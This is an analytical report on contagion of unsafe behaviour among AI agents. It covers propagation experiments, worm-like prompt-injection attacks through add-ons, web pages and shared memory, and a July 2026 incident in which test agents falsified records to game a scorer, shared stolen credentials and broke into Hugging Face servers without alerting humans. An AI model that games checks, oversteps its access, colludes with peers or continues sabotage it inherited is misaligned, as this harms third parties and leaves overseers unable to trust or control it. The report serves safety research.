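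The researchers also tested whether removing the themes weakened the messages. In the coding team, infection fell when a model rewrote the messages without the themes, especially for the harmful messages. It also fell, usually by less, when the rewrite kept some of the themes, so rewriting itself caused part of the drop. In the chain, most ideological messages did worse without the themes, but the one for American dominance did not. Action messages did about as well overall, though one did much worse and one did much better.

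The themes therefore seem to help somewhat, perhaps by making harmful content more acceptable to agents. But some messages also spread well when the researchers bred them from scratch with the themes forbidden. A filter that looked for talk of nodes and resonance would miss these messages.

A further experiment tested whether the themes make a model more likely to contact others. The researchers compared the internal activity of two open models when they read messages with and without the themes, then added that difference to the models' activity while they decided what to do. Both models contacted other agents more often. However, the messages with the themes may also have urged the reader more strongly to spread them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

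### When something other than persuasion does the copying

In the mind virus experiments, an agent had to accept a message and then choose to send it on. Other attacks skip one or both steps, either because software copies the message or because agents pass on an influence without noticing.

The early examples relied on stored text and images. Morris II, published in 2024, was a self-copying attack on email assistants that drew on stored emails when writing new ones. Later that year, *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, studied instructions that passed from model to model inside a multi-agent system. Papadopoulos and colleagues group both with attacks in which a shared memory stores incoming material unchanged. The system copies the material, so no agent has to be persuaded by it. *AgentWorm*, which presents its own attack as an advance on Morris II, describes the earlier attack as limited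 to a single hop and as ending once the assistant retrieved different emails.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents, all running the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5. In each round the agents formed random pairs. One agent asked a question about an image from its album, and the other answered and automatically stored the image in its own album. The researchers gave one agent an image altered so that any agent holding it would tend to retrieve it whatever the topic, and would then produce harmful questions or answers. Nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

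Their model of the spread is a version of the arithmetic of R with recovery added. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a questioner passes it to a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then:

change in c per round = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is divided by two because only the questioner can pass the image on, and only half the agents ask questions in a round. The image spreads if β is more than 2γ and dies out otherwise. When it spreads, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share is 75 per cent. If agents lose the image four times as often, so that γ = 0.4, the image dies out.

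In this simulation, an agent lost the image when newer ones pushed it out of the album, so longer albums meant slower recovery. Population size had little effect on how long the image took to spread. Gu and colleagues calculated that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

The speed depended on conditions that favoured the attack. Every agent ran the same model, met others at random and stored whatever image its partner sent. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model now. The result is good evidence that a network's size alone doesn't stop this kind of spread, but it doesn't show how agents running a mix of current models would respond.

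### Installed add-ons and shared pages

*AgentWorm*, first published as *ClawWorm*, tested attacks on the actual OpenClaw software in an isolated network. It compared three ways for an infected agent to spread the attack: sharing a link to a web page that contained the instructions, recommending an add-on (known as a skill) whose set-up instructions carried the attack, and sending the full text in a message. The attack's payload either collected information about the machine, wasted its computing power or fetched further commands from outside.

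An attack counted as successful only if the target wrote the attack into its own configuration, executed the payload after a restart and then passed the attack on during an ordinary exchange. In 2,250 trials with five models, 63 per cent of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 82 per cent for attacks delivered through an add-on, 55 per cent for those sent by direct message and 51 per cent for those placed on a web page. By model, it ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5.

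These figures partly reflect repeated attempts, since the infected agent could try up to three times in each trial, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. On the first attempt, the success rate was 22 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and 62 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. These first-attempt rates may be a better guide to busy channels, where a person might notice the second or third request.

The researchers then ran 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with the add-on, 4.1 with the web page and 3.0 with direct messages. The web page and the add-on stayed the same however many agents had shared them. The direct message had to pass through a model each time and lost force, so a coordinator's order could become a suggestion from a peer. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same weakness in messages that agents reworded. The chain tests appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the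 paper's default model and the one that complied most often, so chains of more resistant agents would probably be shorter.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that success depends on the route and not on the payload. Averaged over all models and routes, the three payloads succeeded in 69, 62 and 57 per cent of trials, a fairly small range. But when GLM-5 agents received the attack by direct message, the payload that collected information succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the one that fetched outside commands only 16 per cent. So for some models the payload made a large difference, much as it did in the mind virus study.

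An agent could also spread the attack without executing its payload. With Kimi-K2.5, the payload ran in 48 per cent of trials, but agents passed the attack on in 55 per cent. The paper calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". A monitor that checked only for harmful commands would miss them. In a separate test of 90 infections, no agent had removed the text from its configuration file after five restarts.

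The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, another program for running agents, after the researchers adapted it. It succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91 per cent for the add-on route on OpenClaw. Hermes loads the full text of an add-on only when an agent needs it, which gave the payload fewer chances to run.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that attacks spread better when software did the copying. Their messages failed to spread through posts on a simulated social network. When they used an installation script that rewrote the agent's persona file directly, the attack spread from one agent to another about 60 per cent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash. They did not test whether it would spread further.

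### Influence that neither agent notices

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied biases that spread without a visible message. They used subliminal prompting, in which text that seems unrelated to a concept makes a model favour that concept. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the biases as preferences for particular animals, which passed between agents in otherwise harmless discussions.

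Weckbecker and colleagues gave the prompt to one agent in a network of six and tested the network with the agents connected in two different ways. The bias weakened with distance from the first agent but remained detectable throughout the network. It spread without any agent having to accept an argument or follow an instruction to pass it on, so an agent checking for self-spreading instructions would find none.

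The effect is also much weaker than the infections in the other studies. The researchers measured how often agents gave the favoured answer, and giving it more often is a much smaller change than abandoning a task. The title of the first version uses the phrase "viral misalignment", while the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, refers to spreading "subliminal biases", which fits the measurement better. The study used six agents, so it also doesn't show how many more hops a weakening bias could survive.

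The success rates of these studies can't rank the routes against each other, because each study counted something different as success.

| Study | What makes the copy | Agents and models | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | An agent that accepts the message and sends it on | Pairs, mainly of Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 20 hops; 55 per cent of meetings when the message was in the carrier's system prompt |
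| Gu and colleagues | An album that stores images automatically | Up to one million agents, all LLaVA-1.5 | Nearly all agents in 27 to 31 rounds |
| *AgentWorm* | A web page, an add-on or an agent's message | OpenClaw agents on five models | 63 per cent of trials; chains of up to 5 hops |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | Six agents in two topologies | A weakening bias throughout the network |

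### Limits of the mind virus experiments

Several features of the mind virus experiments, besides the long conversations between idle agents in the chain, probably made spread easier than it would be in practice. The agents started in nearly empty environments. In the chain, the software connected each agent to a partner and told it about the connection, which encouraged it to start talking. Agents in the chain could also edit their own system prompts, which many real agents cannot do. The coding team was the more realistic of the two settings, but it was new to its project and worked together in an unnatural way.

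Other features of the setup may have limited spread or hidden its effects. Sessions were short, so infected agents had little time to pursue a goal or try again after a refusal, and they had few ways to reach the outside world. The researchers didn't try to perfect their search, and they didn't give it known jailbreaks. The search also tended to produce messages that openly asked to be spread, so subtler ones might behave differently.

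The choice of models could bias the results in either direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned most of their messages to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small, fast models chosen partly for their susceptibility, so the infection rates are probably on the high side. But a message may fail on another model only because nobody tuned one to that model. The researchers tried to breed a message that would spread on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and failed, but they made no comparable attempt for most of the other models.

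The effect of long contexts is also unknown. An agent halfway through a month of work has far more text in its context than any agent in these experiments had. A stranger's message might have little effect among so much text, or it might go unnoticed at first and influence the agent later.

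## What has happened in real agent populations?

The most detailed record of agents influencing each other outside a propagation experiment comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had planted a message among them. They found a way to communicate, exchanged methods and divided up the work, and about 700 of them attacked a company outside their assigned tasks. The mind virus experiments left open whether behaviour that nobody designed to spread would spread anyway. The incident is directly relevant to that question, although it is hard to tell how much of what happened was the result of behaviour spreading between agents.

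On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

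### How the attack came about

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox, and meant them to work alone without internet access. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal repository, where an agent could see traces of what others were fetching.

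The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which would make those tasks impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its own task was impossible left a note in the repository asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

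Most of them were trying to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

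The attack grew out of that search. Some agents hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for the rest, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join. According to OpenAI, they then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

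At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Because the agents did not end the attack themselves, the drop in activity cannot be used to estimate recovery. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

### The conditions of the test

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the benchmark without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It also left out its product system prompts and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents and had never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

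Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that OpenAI used models with reduced cyber refusals. It also says that OpenAI disabled its monitoring systems, which is too broad, because a security tool was running and raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack, and on 19 July, after it. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents that were using the repository as an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance at the time.

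After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on the same benchmark. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the software and system prompt of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own figure, and the company has a clear interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. Still, the incident is weak evidence about how often agents in ordinary use would start such an attack, and better evidence about what a large group of agents does once a few have started.

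### What passed between the agents

The clearest examples of propagation are technical methods. Many agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions so that an imagined scorer would see a legitimate solution. METR found at least three agents that did this alone on a small scale on 9 July, but their methods did not spread. Later that afternoon, another agent posted a reusable package of code. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had altered their own records, and some had posted improvements. The total eventually reached at least 96. METR reconstructed the times of these events, so the order could be wrong. If it is right, agents with similar abilities and the same goal rarely found the method alone but readily adopted it once another agent had packaged it.

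Conventions also spread, though not always from a single source. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. About eight hours after that, another agent set up a mailbox, and a neighbour inspected and copied it within minutes. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. By 13 July, more than 19,000 messages used mailboxes. That total alone doesn't show that at least two agents had invented the mailbox separately.

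Work assignments spread beyond the agents that first received them. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became the board's main coordinator. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

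Some agents accepted the group's aims even when this could harm their own work. They ran experiments that could crash their own session or make their task unsolvable, because the result would be useful to the board. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay, and finally decided to keep its promise because the information would be valuable to many others. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. These cases suggest that agents adopted an aim that was not part of their own task. But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, because they had seen their flag in a way that would disqualify them, so they had less to lose than the language of sacrifice suggests.

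Restraint could also pass between agents. One agent found that it could send email from a sandbox the group had hijacked, and it asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Their restraint was limited, since both belonged to a group that was breaking into computer systems at the time. METR describes only one agent that refused outright to join the attack because the attack was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

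Agents can spread methods and aims through a large population while coordinating rather badly. The messages on the board show that agents overwrote each other's work, set off false alarms and accidentally impersonated one another. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a swarm to a colony of bees, which may be better viewed as having a single mind, but the messages show more friction than that comparison suggests.

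### Contagion, self-selection and common cause

Three things could explain why so many agents joined the same attack. The first is contagion, in which agents joined because other agents had joined or had proposed the attack. The second is self-selection, since the board may have attracted agents already inclined to cheat. The third is a common cause, such as shared training or the same broken task, which may have pushed many agents in the same direction without any contact between them.

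Some of the evidence for contagion comes from the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson concludes from such reasoning that the behaviour seems to have spread from agent to agent, but says it is not yet clear how strong the effect is. The agent quoted here gave two reasons for continuing, first that the task was impossible and then that its peers were doing it.

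The timing is stronger evidence. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Participation was at about 20 per cent when an agent confirmed the method for reading Hugging Face's files, and it climbed steeply over the following hours. The agents' model, tasks and inclination to cheat were the same before and after the method appeared on the board, so something they read there must have changed what most of them were doing.

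These agents may have joined because a peer's post showed them a working method, not because it persuaded them. An agent that was willing to attack Hugging Face on the first day but didn't know how would also have joined on 11 July. METR had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons. According to the labels, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of other runs. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, but if they are roughly right, most agents saw the attack as a way to get something they already wanted.

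The number of participants also cannot be converted into a reproduction number. Content passed along through private conversations needs several hops to reach hundreds of agents, but a single post on a shared board can reach every reader in one hop, so 700 agents could in principle have joined without any of them recruiting another. The board's growth is equally ambiguous. It gained 53 agents in the first three hours and only 23 in the next three, and many of the later arrivals came when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. A graph of membership over time would therefore look like an epidemic curve but would largely reflect OpenAI's launch schedule.

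There is also good evidence for self-selection. Agents generally found the board while searching the repository for a way to cheat, and those with impossible tasks had the most reason to search. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved before. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had more time to get stuck and look for a way to cheat.

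Anderson also suggests that agents that were already misbehaving may have been easier to influence, because the conduct of others justified what they were doing anyway. This could also explain why none of them tried to report or stop the group. If so, the 90 per cent rate of joining measures how susceptible agents are when they are already looking for a way to cheat. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to an ordinary agent that receives the same messages while its work is going well.

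The evidence for a common cause goes back to May, as agents had turned to improvised message boards and other people's Hugging Face accounts well before 8 July. During a training run in May, an agent that could not find a file left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a first message board. Later that month, in unrelated research, agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

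On 6 July, after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased every message in the old one. In effect, this tested whether the practice of leaving notes depended on those messages. Agents were communicating again by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. The agent that started the main board about five hours later did not know about these new exchanges, so at least two agents had found the idea independently within hours of each other.

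The most likely reason is that they had learnt it in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. The company traces this to practice with an official tool for collaboration between agents. It also found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the proper tools failed. Every copy of the model starts with the habits learnt this way, so agents don't need to pass them to each other in messages.

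A common cause can also make contagion easier. A model that has learnt to look for other agents' notes will probably be more likely to act on them, so the same training could explain both the boards and new arrivals' willingness to join in. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model, and messages that led other agents to deviate from their goals.

The evidence fits an account in which training and broken tasks made many agents inclined to cheat, some of them found the board while looking for a way to do it, and they then picked up methods, assignments and a target there. It is much less certain whether the board made any agent willing to do something it would otherwise have refused. That is the kind of contagion that would matter most for agents whose tasks are not broken.

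### What would separate the explanations

The most useful missing evidence is how agents that never found the board behaved. METR examined only agents that had used it at some point, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and some of the others must have had the same impossible tasks. If those agents attacked outside systems about as often as the board's users did, the board did little to make agents willing to attack. If they mostly gave up or cheated only within their own sandboxes, contagion becomes much more plausible. Agents that failed to find the board may simply have been less persistent or had smaller budgets, so the comparison would need to account for those differences.

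Researchers could remove that difficulty by restarting an agent from the point just before it read about the attack and varying what it saw next. One version would leave the board empty, another would describe the method without mentioning that anyone had used it, and a third would report that many agents had joined but not describe the method. Comparing the versions would show how much of the effect came from learning the method and how much from knowing that others had joined.

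| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contagion | Agents restarted before they read the posts join far less often when the posts are missing |
| Self-selection | Agents placed on the board at random join far less often than agents that found it themselves |
| Common cause | Agents with the same model and the same impossible tasks attack outside systems about as often with no board |

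The explanations are compatible, so the experiment could produce more than one of these results. It is also hard to run on the agents that matter most. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and METR could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, and METR had 122 transcripts in which it used the board, but it may react differently from a model trained to be unusually persistent.

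The agents' own explanations cannot settle whether an idea spread between them or arose independently. The agent that started the main board believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, and did not fully realise that it had given them the idea. An agent may also believe that it reached a decision alone when a post had suggested it. METR's analysis has a similar weakness. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

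### Reusing what other agents left behind

Agents can also influence later agents after they themselves have stopped running. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository. OpenAI reports that they used it to regain administrator access. Similar training may have given both models the habit of looking for such openings, but the new agents could not have used this material if the earlier ones had not left it there. As with the credentials on the board, the earlier agents passed on a means of getting access and did not have to persuade the new agents to want it.

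The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related case in August. According to Anderson, an agent attempted a real supply-chain attack while the institute was testing the cyber abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in different test runs also used public code repositories to coordinate, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

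The case shows that unsanctioned coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson considers it less egregious than the attack on Hugging Face. He again cautions about self-selection, since an agent that picks up another's account was probably already looking for something like it. He also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to work with sub-agents in similar ways, so their agents' behaviour may have a common cause. An account is a resource and carries no instruction to pass anything on, so reusing one is propagation only if the agents that do so leave accounts or instructions of their own for later agents.

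In another episode, OpenAI agents used a public wiki as a message board to exchange answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki in this way. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction from DSEWiki's revision histories that identified about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. That count depends on how the agents labelled themselves.

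The number of posts does not show how many agents took part or whether one led another to the site. Wu and colleagues note that agents could have converged on a shared board through another channel not yet recognised, through something common to their tasks, or by discovering it independently. Information on the open web could also have led them there. The revision history could in principle help, because it preserves the order of the posts. If new agents regularly repeated distinctive wording or used methods that had appeared only in earlier posts, copying would be the best explanation. Explaining how they reached the site would still require a record of what they had read beforehand.

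A public board is also harder for a company to clean up than its own private repository. OpenAI could wipe its repository in a day, though the agents started again within two days. A company cannot wipe a website that someone else owns, and other owners' agents may read whatever remains there.

An incident can involve many agents without any spread between them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for an espionage campaign. The group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to sub-agents, which got the work past safeguards that checked each piece separately. The sub-agents did the tasks the group's system assigned them, and none had to adopt an idea from a peer or pass one on. The case is therefore an example of misuse of a multi-agent system and provides no evidence about R.

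### Moltbook, an open network

All the cases of unsanctioned coordination above come from training or testing, where one organisation runs many copies of a few models on similar tasks. Moltbook, the social network for agents, is closer to the open population people often imagine when they think of an idea going viral among agents. Several self-spreading messages appeared there, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that any spread very successfully.

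In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the agents on OpenAI's board adopted a great deal from each other in a few days. One difference is that posts on that board offered credentials, code or test results to agents that were stuck on a problem and wanted such help. A post that asks its readers to repeat it usually offers no help with their own tasks. It has to persuade them to take on extra work, and in the mind virus experiments, agents with a job to do were harder to persuade than idle ones.

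The populations also differed in how similar their agents were. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a single model, so a message that one of them found convincing or easy to decipher was likely to have the same effect on the rest. METR noticed that agents often understood extremely terse messages at once, and suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. On an open network, owners can choose different models and give them different instructions, and even a message that works on many agents has to compete with everything else agents post.

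The absence of observed outbreaks on Moltbook is only moderately reassuring because, by the 3/n rule, it gives just an upper limit on how often they occur under the conditions searched. Repeated text is also an unreliable sign of spread between agents. An agent's owner can tell it what to post, so a phrase that appears on many accounts may have spread among people. Agents can also reword an idea as they pass it on, and a search for repeated text would then miss a real outbreak.

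A search for self-spreading posts would also miss most of what happened on OpenAI's board. The messages there were largely questions, offers of help, results and pieces of files, and agents took them up because they were useful. Similar exchanges on an open network would look like ordinary cooperation until someone examined what the agents were working on.

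## Why do agents adopt from their peers conduct they rarely start themselves?

An agent that starts unsafe conduct has to think of it and act first, while an agent that joins in often finds a worked-out plan, results that seem to support it, and peers that have gone ahead without a penalty. A test in which no peer has already misbehaved measures only whether a model starts such conduct, so a model can pass it easily and still be quick to follow others.

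Wu and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab base their epidemic account on the difference between starting prohibited conduct and adopting it from a peer. They call it an accidental mutation when an agent on a legitimate task turns to a prohibited strategy it has not seen in use. An agent stuck on a hard problem might propose to fetch the restricted answers, for example. This changes only the course of that session, not the model's weights. For contagion, the strategy must have a path to another agent, and that agent must act on it. An agent recovers when it notices the problem and stops, or when an operator resets or isolates it, but it can be infected again.

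Contagion doesn't require a team, because shared infrastructure can link runs that their operators meant to keep separate.

### A benchmark for joining

To measure how recipients behave, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which an agent does an administrative or technical job, such as handling a refund, releasing software or processing patient records. The agent has four tools. Two let it inspect the situation and discover why one action is forbidden, another carries out that action, and the last resolves the problem safely. The scenarios run in an isolated simulator whose log the agent cannot alter, and the score counts only forbidden actions that the agent completes.

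Each model faced three versions of every scenario. In the first it had a legitimate task, in the second it received a malicious request, and in the third the researchers inserted an unsafe work history. To create this history, they gave the same malicious request to a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals, which made both inspections and then issued the harmful command. They cut the record off before the command's result, presented it to the model under test as its own earlier work, and told it only to continue.

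The main results cover four "routes", each a model accessed through a particular provider. The figures are the percentage of scenarios in which the agent completed the forbidden action.

| Route | Legitimate task | Malicious request | Inserted history | Increase over the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 points |
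| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 | 35 points |

The jump from 0–5 per cent on legitimate tasks to 40–95 per cent with an inserted history is hard to interpret by itself. The inserted history contains a malicious request and the legitimate task does not, so a model that simply obeys malicious requests would show the same jump. Qwen comes close to doing this, since it completed the forbidden action in 95 per cent of scenarios with the history and in 90 per cent with only a direct request.

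The paired design deals with this problem because the second and third versions use the same malicious request, tools, target and starting state. Any difference in results is therefore the effect of presenting the request as work in progress. GLM-5.3 did no harm in 80 per cent of scenarios when the request was direct, so an assessor might reasonably have called it fairly robust. With the inserted history, it did harm in more than half of them.

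In the paired comparison, the history changed nine of DeepSeek's outcomes from harmless to harmful and none from harmful to harmless. It changed two of Qwen's outcomes to harmful and one to harmless, a difference that could easily be chance. Each model ran each version of a scenario only once, so repeating the runs could change any of these figures by a few cases.

The effect also appeared on a route that its provider labels GPT-5.5, although the researchers had to supply the last command as ordinary text. Among 18 complete pairs, five changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way.

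The benchmark has far too few legitimate tasks, 20 per model, to measure how often such deviations arise naturally. It also doesn't demonstrate a chain of transmission, since no recipient passed anything on to a third agent. And the inserted history looked like the agent's own work, whereas a peer's message would normally arrive as text from somebody else, which the agent can question or ignore. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 40–95 per cent as the chance of infection per contact when calculating spread.

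### Inherited work and a peer's request

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested the same models with both a peer's request and inherited work. They placed models in small teams with a scripted teammate that caused a particular problem. In some tests the teammate kept pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in at least 93 per cent of these tests, and seven open-weight models resisted in 75 per cent on average.

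In other tests, the model took over a session in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. To pass, it had to repair the work, tell the team and make no false claims about it. The leading models passed 81 per cent of these tests, but 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. Pass rates ranged from 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

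Most of the failures were in coding. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the model had pointed out that the cheat was wrong but kept it. Leaving a cheat in place is a milder failing than completing a forbidden action, and the pressure and takeover tests used different tasks, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, GLM-5.3 shows much the same pattern here as in RogueHandoff-20. It resisted the insistent teammate in 81 per cent of tests but passed only 53 per cent of takeovers.

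The UK AI Security Institute found a similar asymmetry at much lower rates. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models as research agents, first giving them opportunities to sabotage the work and then placing them partway through an attempt at sabotage that had already begun. The institute reports no unprompted sabotage by any model, but Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

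Estimates of how often a model continues an unsafe course run from 3 to 95 per cent. The studies differ in their models, the kind of harm and how they built the history, so probably no single figure describes how susceptible agents in general are. In all of the studies, models did worse when the unsafe course was already under way.

### The pull of work already under way

One explanation is that a model tends to finish what its context shows it doing. To test how much of the unsafe history is needed, Wu and colleagues inserted only the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of it. DeepSeek completed no forbidden actions with these partial histories, but did so in 85 per cent of scenarios with the full history. GLM-5.3 Flash completed them in 5, 20 and 5 per cent of scenarios with the partial histories, and in 40 per cent with the full one.

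The length of the history seems to have mattered less than whether it ended in a command that was ready to run. With a partial history, GLM had six harmful outcomes in the 22 runs where the history was cut off after a complete command, and none in the 38 runs where it was cut off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. The researchers did not vary the type of ending independently of the content, so this finding is tentative.

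DeepSeek's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because a measure that counts only harm would treat a failure to solve the problem as resistance. In its 60 runs with a partial history, DeepSeek never used the tool that would have resolved the problem safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38.

Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons why a full history is so effective. The recipient may assume somebody has already approved the plan, or the accurate results of the two inspections may lend credibility to the bad decision that follows. A ready-made command may also influence a model more than the same idea in prose. To find out which parts of the history matter, they propose an experiment that would remove the observations, the plan and the final command separately and in every combination.

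*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) separates the effect of a history of unsafe conduct from the effect of an instruction to follow it. The study gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which they had already taken three unsafe steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it, and asked them to choose between two safe and two unsafe next steps. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with their earlier conduct, they chose one in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios.

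The added sentence had little effect without an unsafe history. After three safe steps, no model chose an unsafe step more than 8 per cent of the time. For those four models, neither the unsafe history nor the added sentence was enough on its own, but the two together almost always were. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, by contrast, chose an unsafe step 76 per cent of the time even under the neutral prompt, though this fell to 47 per cent when the options appeared in a different order.

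Past conduct alone may explain what some models do, while others also need something that looks like permission to continue. The instruction to continue in RogueHandoff-20 may have served as that permission, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to past conduct.

The exact percentages in "History Anchors" should be read with some caution. The models only stated a choice, with reasoning switched off, and answered each scenario once. Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe step in 91 per cent of scenarios in the main test but in only about 70 per cent in a later test, although both tests used three unsafe steps and the added sentence.

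A model's answers about a situation may not show what it would do when it resumes work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code during a government test. The investigators asked models whether the maintainer was a real person, then compared their answers with their behaviour when they resumed the task. The two did not match in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The mismatch was slight at most in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and absent in Opus 5.5, which did not attack.

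### Messages that look like instructions

A second explanation is that agents obey messages from peers because these resemble orders from an owner. But the leading models refused nearly all of the insistent teammate's plainly unsafe requests, which counts against a strong version of this explanation, at least for those models.

The agents were more likely to go along with a peer when the request looked harmless. In one coding task, a teammate switched off a faulty test and asked Claude Opus 5.5 only to approve the change. Claude did so three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. Claude refused every time when a similar check protected people with a sesame allergy.

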